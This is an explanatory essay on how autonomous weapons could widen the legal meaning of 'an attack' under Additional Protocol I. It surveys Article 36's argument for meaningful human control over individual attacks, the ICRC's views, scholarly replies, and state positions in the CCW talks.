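# How autonomous weapons could stretch the legal meaning of "an attack"

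## What the law of war means by an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. Much of it applies to each "attack" separately, and somebody must judge beforehand whether each attack would be lawful. Suppose a commander activates a weapon that will fly over twenty square kilometres of farmland for six hours, search for armoured vehicles and fire on the ones it detects. It destroys five, in five different places, at times the commander neither chose nor knew beforehand. The commander made one decision, but the main treaty on the subject does not settle whether this was one attack or five. The answer matters because it determines how many of these legal judgments are required.

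An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Engaging a target means applying force to it, with one shot or several. States have not agreed on a definition, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The study's own definition is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, explains that sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised pattern for a type of target. This does not require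 artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the description, as do some of the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, but a drone whose pilot picks each target does not.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the meetings began in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts now continues the work, and the parties gave it ten days of sessions in 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

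Article 36, a British non-profit that Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded in January 2011, has tried to shape those talks. It is named after a treaty article that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they field it. The group worries that, with autonomous weapons, "an attack" could come to cover so much that the legal judgement about it becomes meaningless.

### The definition and what it leaves out

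The legal meaning of "attack" comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 49(1) defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...".

The legal meaning of "attack" is wider than the ordinary one. Soldiers who fire from a trench at an advancing column are attacking it in the legal sense, although an observer would call them the defenders. A single sniper's shot can also be an attack. Military manuals in many countries use the word differently. "Armed attack" is a separate concept, which belongs to the body of law on when a state may resort to force.

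The definition is broad and sets no limit on how long one attack may last, how large an area it may cover or how many targets it may include. It can be used to judge whether an act is an attack, but not to count how many attacks have taken place. Boulanin and colleagues similarly note that Article 49 does not specify when an attack begins or ends. They add that the problem predates autonomous weapons, because it arises with any weapon, such as a mine, that takes effect long after the decision to use it.

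States have argued at length over a different part of the definition, which is what counts as violence. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects national positions on whether a cyber operation can be an attack. Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while France, Germany and Japan, among others, think that disabling a system can be enough. A government could take either side without having a view on whether five strikes by one weapon make one attack or five.

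### The duties that attach to each attack

The Protocol does not specify how large an attack must be. This matters because most of its protection for civilians depends on whether an act counts as an "attack". Lawyers group the rules under three principles: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it if they surrender or their wounds leave them defenceless. Article 51(4) builds on this rule by prohibiting indiscriminate attacks. It covers attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", as well as attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at such an objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An army that shells a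 district blindly in the hope of hitting soldiers violates this prohibition even if soldiers are there.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it passes two tests at the same time. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank passes the first test by its nature, more or less wherever it stands. Other objects pass only temporarily. The ICRC's examples include a hotel that is housing troops, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle becomes a civilian object again when that use ends. A judgement under Article 52(2) can therefore go out of date. If there is doubt about whether a house,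 school or place of worship is in military use, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares the harm and advantage expected at the time of the decision, so the actual death toll, high or low, does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful. The treaty does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Two expected civilian deaths might be acceptable in an attack on an army headquarters but excessive in an attack on one supply truck. Because the rule weighs the harm and advantage of a particular attack, a commander cannot assess either without knowing where that attack ends.

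Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules workable. Under Article 57(2), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. The article also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the duty to verify does not require certainty.

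Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty that applies after the decision to attack. The attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Like the duty to warn, this duty does not specify who must act.

Article 36 (2016), in a background paper for a CCW meeting, takes "those who plan or decide" to mean human beings, and so does the ICRC. On this reading, a machine that fires at a certain heat pattern carries out a process that a commander took into account when judging whether the attack would be lawful, but the machine does not apply the law itself. Boulanin and colleagues found that states and experts disagree about whether a weapon may carry out part of the required evaluation. Some would allow it if the weapon's effects stay lawful, while others think the evaluation has to be human however good the technology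 becomes. The CCW's expert group did agree in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons.

Some obligations do not depend on how attacks are counted. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of "military operations", a broader term than "attacks", and Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. The commander in the farmland case owes constant care in the fifth hour of the flight as much as in the first. This makes the size of an attack somewhat less important, but the more exact duties, to verify the target and weigh the harm, are still tied to attacks.

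### Why the size of the unit matters

What counts as one attack determines how often a person has to make these judgements. If the commander launched one attack, a single set of judgements covers everything the weapon does in six hours. If the commander launched five, the law requires someone to determine five times that the target is a military objective, and to weigh harm against advantage each time. Whether the commander can make all five sets of judgements before activating the weapon depends on when an attack begins, which is also disputed.

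The commander also has to judge different things. With one vehicle, the commander can consider the road it is on, its direction and the farmhouse fifty metres away. When the judgement covers six hours and twenty square kilometres, it has to be about vehicles of a certain type, wherever they may turn up, and whatever civilians might be expected to pass. That is still a judgement, and it may be sound if the area is empty, but it is much less reliable if farming families use the same roads and the commander cannot tell when.

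Article 36 is interested in small units for the practical reason that assessing particular events, over a shorter period and a narrower area, can identify the risks to civilians more accurately. As a claim about information, this is hard to dispute if the surroundings are the same. But Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land, so area and duration are only rough guides to what the commander can foresee.

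Nobody in this debate proposes counting every shot as a separate attack, which would require a machine-gunner to make a new legal judgement several times a second. Armies have long fired many rounds at many things on one order. A battery may put forty shells into a defended position, or a formation of aircraft may bomb the runway, hangars and fuel store of the same airfield. It would be odd to insist that neither could be a single attack. The wording of Article 57 fits this practice, since it requires those who decide on "an attack", in the singular, to verify "the objectives to be attacked", in the plural. In a 2019 paper for the CCW, which Boulanin and colleagues quote, the United States similarly argued that one firing of a weapon might be only part of an attack. The NGO Article 36 also accepts that an attack "may involve multiple kinetic events against multiple specific target objects".

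There also has to be a limit on how much fighting counts as one attack. If a whole campaign were one attack, a general could approve it once, based on its overall purpose, and months of fighting could follow with no further judgement about any particular target. Strikes that were plainly unlawful on their own could go unnoticed in an assessment of the campaign as a whole.

Article 51(5)(a), on bombardment, is the closest the Protocol comes to limiting the size of an attack. It classes as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town or village as a single objective. If a town has a barracks at one end and an ammunition depot at the other, an army may not draw a circle around both and shell everything inside it. The rule applies only where civilians or civilian objects are concentrated, and it does not limit how many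 targets one attack may take on separately, or over how many hours. It probably does not cover the farmland case unless there is a village in the twenty square kilometres.

The dispute is therefore about degree. Five vehicles may or may not be too many for one decision, and Article 36 does not set a limit. It argues that an attack must have some boundary in space, time or concept for the duties in Articles 51, 52 and 57 to work.

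## How one human decision can come to cover many targets

Some weapons already found their own targets when the CCW talks began, and Article 36 based its argument on them. Its November 2013 memorandum for delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, uses the sensor-fused munition as its main example. A gun or aircraft delivers this munition over an area that a commander has chosen. The munition's sensors scan the area for an object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. After launch, the commander cannot influence which object it strikes.

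Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. In an updated memorandum of May 2014, Article 36 complained that neither the manufacturers nor the states that fielded such munitions had published which civilian objects might match the pattern, or how they had tested for such matches.

The 2014 memorandum also discusses the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. It compares radar echoes with a stored signature, ignores those that do not match, and keeps searching until it finds a match or destroys itself. Its users can program it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box. Even with these limits, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor the missile until impact, which led to extra mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

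When a weapon searches for targets on its own, nobody picks the individual target, but people still decide what pattern it looks for, where it searches and for how long. The advocacy group Article 36 wanted states to keep those choices narrow. A Brimstone missile is also physically limited to hitting one vehicle, so an army that wants to destroy five has to launch at least five missiles. A weapon that carries several munitions and stays in the air for hours is not limited to one target per launch.

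### From a wider search to a wider attack

The 2013 memorandum warned that claims of better sensors and software could lead states to let weapons operate alone over "ever wider areas for longer periods of time". The concern then was mainly the weapon's reach. The 2014 version added that states should discuss the boundaries of an individual attack. In remarks to the CCW in April 2015, Article 36 made the connection explicit, saying that more autonomy "risks expanding the notion of an attack".

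Richard Moyes set out the full argument in two papers from April 2016, one written for Article 36 and the other with Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. Both papers start from the view that the law addresses people, not machines. Moyes's colleague Thomas Nash had already told delegates that commanders must make "deliberative case by case judgements" about individual attacks (Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems*). The law sets no limit on the size of an attack, but this mattered less with most older weapons because someone had to aim at each target, or at least at its location.

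Autonomy weakens this practical limit. Roff and Moyes point out in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon may be able to strike objects that are far apart and share only a target class. A commander might order it to destroy every mobile radar in a province. One radar may be in a forest and another beside a market, and the commander may know nothing about either place.

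Military planners distinguish three levels of war. At the tactical level, a unit fights for a particular bridge or hill. At the operational level, commanders combine many such fights into a campaign, and at the strategic level they decide what the campaigns are meant to achieve. Roff and Moyes hold that the legal judgement about an attack belongs at the tactical level, and that an order from higher up cannot replace it. They fear that autonomy will shift the meaning of "attack" towards the higher levels. A commander who sends a weapon after every radar in the province would still make a judgement about "an attack", as the law requires, but it would be as general as a judgement about a campaign. It could be sound on average and still overlook the civilians near a particular radar, such as those in a market.

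This is why Roff and Moyes think it is not enough to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law. They call the law malleable, which can be useful when it needs to adapt, but also lets states stretch it through abuse, intended or not. If states stretch the meaning of "attack" far enough, a commander can comply with the law without having considered any particular target.

The argument combines a reading of the law with a less certain forecast. The papers of 2013 to 2016 cite no government that had called a long search over a wide area a single attack. A government could also allow such a search and count each strike as a separate attack. That would keep the legal meaning of "an attack" narrow, but the commander would have no more information if all the judgements still had to be made before launch. The loss of information is therefore a problem even if the legal meaning never changes.

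### How quickly a commander's knowledge thins out

In its 2015 remarks, Article 36 said that a user has less control over a weapon's effects when the weapon operates for longer or over a wider area, when its target profile is broader, or when more people and objects in the area match that profile.

An invented example, not taken from Article 36, shows how area and time combine. Suppose one weapon searches a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre for 10 minutes, and another searches a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres for 6 hours. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the second weapon covers 100 times the area (about 314 square kilometres rather than about 3), and it searches for 36 times as long. Multiplying the two, the second commander has 3,600 times as much space and time to understand.

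Suppose a tractor matching the target profile appears in each square kilometre once every ten hours on average. The smaller search has about a one-in-twenty chance of encountering one. In the larger search, the commander should expect about 190. The other two factors on Article 36's list change how often matching tractors appear. A profile that accepts any warm engine makes matches more frequent, and so does harvest time.

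The figure of 3,600 measures how much there is to know, but the danger may grow much more slowly. If the extra ground is empty desert, the commander may need only one fact about it. A weapon with four munitions can hit at most four of the 190 tractors. Moyes argues that time matters even on quiet ground because the commander's intentions may change after launch.

Moyes gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are close together, in a bounded area that the commander knows, it may be reasonable for one weapon to strike them individually in a single attack. He then imagines them spread over a wider and wider area, about which the commander knows less and less. At some point the legal assessment becomes unreasonable, but Article 36 concedes that the law alone does not fix that point. Each extra kilometre makes little difference, so there is no obvious place to object. The meaning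 of "an attack" could therefore plausibly widen by degrees, and it is hard to propose a limit that does not look arbitrary.

### The rule Article 36 draws from this

Moyes concludes that a machine may not proceed from one attack to another unless a person makes a legal judgement about each one and can act on it in time. He also concludes that a machine may not set its own military objective. He presents both limits as consequences of existing law, so they would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified a target.

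Since one attack can include several shots, the rule does not require a person to approve each shot. Roff returned to the subject in 2024 in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, writing that meaningful human control never meant physical control over a weapon, and that nobody physically controls an arrow after its release. She understands meaningful human control as the processes and rules people create to govern the use of force. She also recalls that Moyes chose the individual attack as the unit of control to limit autonomous weapons in time and space, for example by confining them to a fixed area.

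In the farmland case, what the commander may do depends on what counts as one attack. If each vehicle is a separate attack, the weapon must wait for a new human judgement after destroying the first, but if the whole six-hour flight is one attack, the rule requires no further judgement. Moyes wants states to agree that human control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. He doesn't propose a limit in kilometres or hours, but he expects such an agreement to shift the focus of legal assessments back towards particular events.

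### Why Article 36 does not trust national weapon reviews

Several governments thought the legal reviews required for new weapons were already a safeguard. At the April 2016 CCW meeting, countries including France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States described how they conduct these reviews (Wareham, 2016, *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots). The British delegation saw no need for a ban in advance if states made sure that a weapon could be used lawfully before approving it. The American delegate proposed that states write a non-binding guide to good reviews (Meier, 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*).

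Moyes replied that a review applies the same tests that autonomous weapons may loosen. Whether a weapon passes could depend on how broadly the reviewer reads "an attack". Suppose she asks whether the farmland weapon can be aimed at a specific military objective. If an attack means one vehicle on one road, she has to ask what a commander would know about that road. If it means six hours of hunting for a type of vehicle, she may be satisfied that the weapon recognises the type.

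This reply is strongest if reviewers actually examine typical attacks. Roff suggests in a 2024 essay that the size of an attack may matter less in a review, which looks at whether a weapon can be used lawfully. A long-range weapon might pass because it would be lawful over an empty desert, whichever reading of "attack" the reviewer chose. But passing on that basis gives little protection against drift, because it leaves open how widely a commander may use the weapon elsewhere. In 2015, the group Article 36 raised a related problem by asking what guidance a review should give a state's own forces if the reviewer does not consider individual attacks.

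Its other objections were practical. In a separate April 2016 briefing, Article 36 counted fewer than thirty states known to have a review process. States do not have to publish their findings, no international body checks them, and states with different legal cultures may reach different conclusions about the same technology. Some governments also had doubts. Wareham records that China called reviews "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms" and that India asked how often they had led a state to reject a weapon.

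These are reasons to want an international rule, but they do not make reviews useless. Article 36 itself later took that position in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), which considers how stronger reviews could help states carry out a future rule.

### How states received the phrase

According to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), the advocacy group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude empty forms of control, such as a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else.

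The phrase spread quickly. At the first expert meeting, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. But many states saw existing law as a robust framework for new weapons, said Matthew Waxman, a law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, in Arms Control Today's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. In April 2015, delegates widely agreed that control mattered but not on how to secure it, according to Morley's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015).

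By 2015, the main complaint about "meaningful human control" was that nobody knew what it meant. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) quotes the chair's report on that year's meeting, which records that several states found the phrase "too vague, subjective and unclear". Crootof shows how widely its supporters could disagree. One state might require a person to approve each action of a weapon, another might want only a human power of veto, and another might consider the original programming sufficient control. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would become a platitude that only seemed to resolve the issue.

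Moyes answered that these critics had missed the point. If states chose "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" instead, they would still have to work out what kind of control met the standard. He offered the phrase as a way to begin that discussion. His answer is fair, at least about the choice of adjective. Crootof also thought vagueness could be an advantage, since states often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first and settle its content later.

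The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". Meier explained that the relationship between people and machines runs through a weapon's whole development and use, not only the moment of engagement. Roff later argued that the two phrases amount to much the same thing, because both place the legal duties on people. But Article 36's full phrase was meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and the American wording specifies no unit. Neither does the compromise that states reached in April 2016, "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". Delegates had argued about "meaningful", but the words meant to prevent drift, "over individual attacks", dropped out.

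### Whether the drift is happening

People were using one decision to cover many targets before this debate began. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft. A person switches the system on, supervises it and can turn it off, but does not approve each shot. These systems had been in service for decades without raising serious doubts about their legality. They show that one activation can cover many engagements without making human judgement meaningless. But they are an easy case, because an incoming missile is always a military object and the system defends a particular ship, vehicle or base.

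The ICRC finds that most current practice still resembles this. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and in almost all cases an operator watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, and the harm to civilians led states to negotiate special treaties.

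The ICRC also sees the limits loosening. In its paper, updated in March 2026, it calls the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons "a fact of contemporary conflicts". It reports that militaries are investing in swarms, bringing artificial intelligence into targeting, and widening the range of targets and situations in which they might use these weapons. Its examples include offensive loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find something to strike. Several of these changes match Article 36's list from 2015. A wider range of targets requires broader or more numerous profiles, and weapons used away from the open sea or a fenced base will encounter more objects that might match those profiles.

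This supports Article 36's prediction about weapons better than its prediction about the law. The ICRC's survey of military practice gives no figures for how long these weapons search or how much ground they cover, and does not report how armed forces count attacks when assessing them. The best evidence of what armies do would be their targeting directives and legal advice, which governments seldom publish.

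## What happens to distinction, proportionality and precautions

When a commander activates a weapon to hunt for trucks, nobody knows yet which trucks it will find, so the commander cannot ask whether a particular truck is carrying soldiers, as they could if they were aiming at just one. This affects each of the three rules on attacks differently. To apply distinction, the commander has to know what the target is. Proportionality also requires knowing who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve. Precautions depend on whether anyone can still act when those facts change.

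### Distinction and the kind of target

The ICRC holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that whatever triggers a strike, anywhere in the weapon's area of operation and at any time while it is active, will be a military objective when the weapon hits it. It says the commander must also allow for any relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable.

Distinction is harder for some targets than for others. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so their status seldom changes within a few hours, and they rarely resemble civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of one type of submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. A requisitioned truck becomes civilian again when the army stops using it, but its signature is the same whether it carries soldiers or a family fleeing the fighting. A better camera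 might show people in the back, but the weapon would also have to determine who they are and why they are travelling.

The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Even these targets require some judgement, because destroying a tank that its crew abandoned last week may offer no military advantage. People are harder to judge because their status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

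The ICRC considers activating a weapon meant for troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the commander does not know what else could trigger it. A longer, wider search gives the weapon more chances to strike the wrong thing, so on this reading it makes more launches unlawful.

### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen

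In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that the duty to verify targets concerns the particular person or object that the weapon will strike. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but a shape on a sensor may still be a lorry rather than a rocket launcher.

Courts and armed forces have read the duty the same way. When the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. Danish and Norwegian military manuals require soldiers to keep reassessing each target until they attack it, even if it is on an approved target list.

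Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. If the commander has already picked the target, people can do most of this work before launch. If the weapon picks the target, the commander can settle the legal question only for a category, such as "hostile air-defence radars", and the weapon has to do at least part of the other three tasks. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify when the weapon is activated.

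How much this matters depends on the weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area and compares radar emissions with a library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on a radar that matches and aborts if that radar switches off. Sari considers this a modest delegation, because the weapon confirms its target by the same feature that defines the target category and then strikes at once.

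Sari's second case is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In its standard use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. He imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among them. It would rely on learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. If it also adjusted those features itself, it could start to change the category of targets that the commander had approved.

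The comparison suggests that the size of the search area alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will satisfy distinction. A commander may know more about what a Harpy will hit across a whole province than about what a truck-hunting weapon will hit in one valley. But the radar signal that a Harpy homes in on doesn't indicate whether civilians are nearby, for example in a market next to the radar.

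### Proportionality and the attack "as a whole"

Both the expected harm to civilians, including foreseeable indirect harm, and the military advantage depend on where and when the weapon strikes. The advantage can also change as the fighting develops. For example, destroying a fifth radar may achieve little if the first four strikes have already opened a safe route for aircraft.

States have long disagreed about how broadly to assess the military advantage of an attack. The ICRC lists ten states, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and Australia, that count the advantage from the attack "as a whole", not only from isolated parts. The US Department of Defense takes a similar view in its law of war manual. This view makes sense because destroying one radar may be worth little by itself but essential to an air raid.

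A commander could stretch this view by pooling the expected harm and military gain from many strikes. Suppose one activation leads to strikes on ten military vehicles, nine alone in fields and one beside a clinic, where the commander would expect a strike to harm eight civilians. Judged alone, the strike beside the clinic may well be excessive, because only one vehicle would be destroyed. If the commander pools all ten strikes, the expected harm is eight civilians for ten vehicles, or 0.8 per vehicle, and the attack may be considered proportionate. With a hundred vehicles and still only one clinic, the figure would fall to 0.08, even though the people at the clinic would be in the same danger. The law sets no exchange rate between civilians and vehicles, so these ratios only illustrate the effect of pooling.

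The ICRC answers that an attack must still be an event with defined limits. Strikes can count together only if they are related, for example because they aim to destroy one composite objective such as an air-defence system. Otherwise the commander must weigh each strike separately. Even when strikes are related, the ICRC would assess the proportionality of each one, using the wider attack to judge that strike's military advantage. If the ten vehicles formed one air-defence unit, destroying the tenth might bring a greater advantage than it first seemed, but the harm to the eight civilians would still count in full against that strike.

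Pooling can also work against the attacker. If sixty people were at risk in the clinic, the whole attack might be excessive, including the nine strikes that would harm no civilians. A commander who knew about the clinic would have to spare the tenth vehicle if that were a feasible way to reduce the harm. Pooling is most dangerous when the commander does not know which vehicle will be near civilians, as is usually the case when someone activates an autonomous weapon.

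Counting the strikes separately does not solve this problem. Suppose the commander knows only that about one vehicle in ten will be near eight civilians. Expected harm then averages 0.8 civilians per strike, so each of the ten strikes might pass the proportionality test. The ICRC avoids this result by requiring that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful, which means the commander must rule out the strike at the clinic. This is a strict reading of the treaty, which refers to harm that "may be expected", and a government could reply that an expectation is a kind of average. Commanders can realistically meet the ICRC's standard only if the weapon is tightly limited. The ICRC therefore asks for limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, and for such weapons to be kept away from civilians.

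Sari goes further and argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen a target. He stresses that the people who launched it must still comply, and sees three ways to do so. The weapon can send its information to a person who assesses proportionality, though this slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though Sari doubts that current AI can handle such judgements. Or its makers can program it to hold fire whenever civilians might be at risk. The third option would protect the clinic if the weapon could recognise the danger, but it would also prevent attacks on many lawful targets. It may also be impractical to avoid every strike that might damage a civilian object.

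### Precautions when nobody is watching

Suppose the commander in the farmland case checks the roads at six in the morning and finds them empty, but by eleven families are driving to market. The ICRC says the attacker's information must be up to date at launch and that, where feasible, the attacker must keep collecting it during the attack. Instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own.

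The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only once the problem "becomes apparent". If nobody is watching the road, the duty still exists, but nothing may ever prompt anyone to carry it out. Any fault then lies mainly in the earlier choice of a weapon that nobody could monitor. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse missing a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. The attacker may have to choose a different weapon if it is feasible to use and would let a person intervene or warn civilians.

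Supervision can restore much of the control over individual strikes that the commander lost at activation. A person who sees the tenth vehicle beside the clinic can assess that strike individually and stop it. This works only if the person receives useful information, has time to think and can still communicate with the weapon. For weapons that nobody can supervise this way, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or disables them, with a backup that switches them off once they no longer serve their purpose.

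Some governments reject a general duty to supervise. They say it could outlaw ordinary missiles that nobody can recall after launch, according to the 2021 study by Boulanin and colleagues for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed, as in air defence. The comparison with missiles is fair for short flights but weaker for a weapon that searches for six hours, because much more can change before it strikes.

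### The case that existing law is enough

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, makes the most direct challenge to a requirement of human judgement. He argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. On his reading, if a machine can verify targets and weigh harm as well as a person, the law gives no reason to forbid it. He thinks the standard should be the "best application possible", whether or not a human achieves it.

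Jensen points out that even now, the person who releases a weapon often does not judge the target. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot cannot see it clearly and relies on the briefing and the aircraft's systems. The example shows that many people can share the legal work. It supports autonomous selection less strongly, because people in the targeting cell had examined that particular target.

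In *Autonomous weapons and human control*, an article on the ICRC's law blog that does not represent the ICRC's position, McFarland (2018) argues that because people write a weapon's software, the commander who uses it is choosing a decision process that humans defined earlier. Attackers may be able to meet their duties by relying on such a system in some circumstances, but may need close human involvement in others. McFarland also accepts that commanders might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave individual targets to the software, which is the change Article 36 fears. McFarland argues that commanders should therefore rely on the software only as far as someone can show that it complies with the law.

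Defenders of existing law can also cite the ICRC's analysis. If commanders may not activate a weapon whose effects they cannot assess, the law already forbids the most worrying launches. Jensen says that states may not field an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the required precautions. He adds that every such weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to new evidence, whether from outside or from its own sensors. The Harpy does this in a limited way when its target radar switches off.

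Several governments have taken this side at the CCW:

- The United Kingdom said in 2019, in a statement that Jensen quotes, that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that existing regulation was inadequate.
- The United States, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander "did not know of" at activation.
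- Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a set of prohibitions and other measures based on existing humanitarian law. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined them by 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

Outside the CCW, the United States told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework", but it also asked states to spell out how the rules apply to these weapons. The ICRC agrees that existing law sets strict limits, but it wants a new treaty partly because states disagree about what those limits are. A rule against launching attacks that a commander cannot assess protects civilians only if states agree on what the commander has to assess. One government may require confidence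 about every possible strike, while another may accept good results on average.

### Whether the rules leave the judgement to people

The main reply to Jensen is that the law is addressed to people, a view the ICRC and Article 36 share. On this view, machines can carry out technical tasks, but only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. SIPRI reports that Switzerland, Venezuela and a group of nine states that includes Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico have argued that the rules require judgements about values and context that are not well suited to automation.

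Sari agrees that the duties bind people, but thinks people may use machines to fulfil them. He challenges the ICRC by arguing that if only humans may make the legal determinations, and nobody can verify the particular target before the weapon finds it, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

The ICRC could answer that the commander makes the legal judgement beforehand, by deciding that anything the weapon might strike would be a lawful target. The weapon then only has to match a pattern. This works well for an enemy submarine but badly for a requisitioned truck, so it fits the ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature. Sari would let capable machines do more. But he says that, other things being equal, people must take part if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine.

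States have not resolved whether a human must personally make the legal assessments. They agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility, but a person can be responsible for a decision process without carrying out every step. The CCW expert group's draft of 5 June 2026 calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes this could mean either that a human must make the assessment or only that a human must answer for it.

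### What better machines could change

Much of the disagreement about distinction depends on how well machines perform. Tests can show how often a weapon mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, whether it detects people near a target and how reliably it aborts. If machines became better than people at these tasks, the case for relying on them would be stronger. According to SIPRI, Australia, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States treat the limits on autonomy largely as a technical question of this kind.

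Better performance would not settle whether the law reserves certain judgements for people, because that is a matter of interpretation. It also would not settle how to pool strikes. Even if a perfect sensor detected eight civilians at the clinic, someone would still have to decide whether to weigh them against one vehicle or ten.

The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so people would have to supply a standard for any weapon that assessed proportionality. They could write it into the software or choose the examples from which the weapon learned it. Either way, they would be deciding how much civilian harm to accept for targets that nobody had yet seen.

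## Where one attack ends and the next begins

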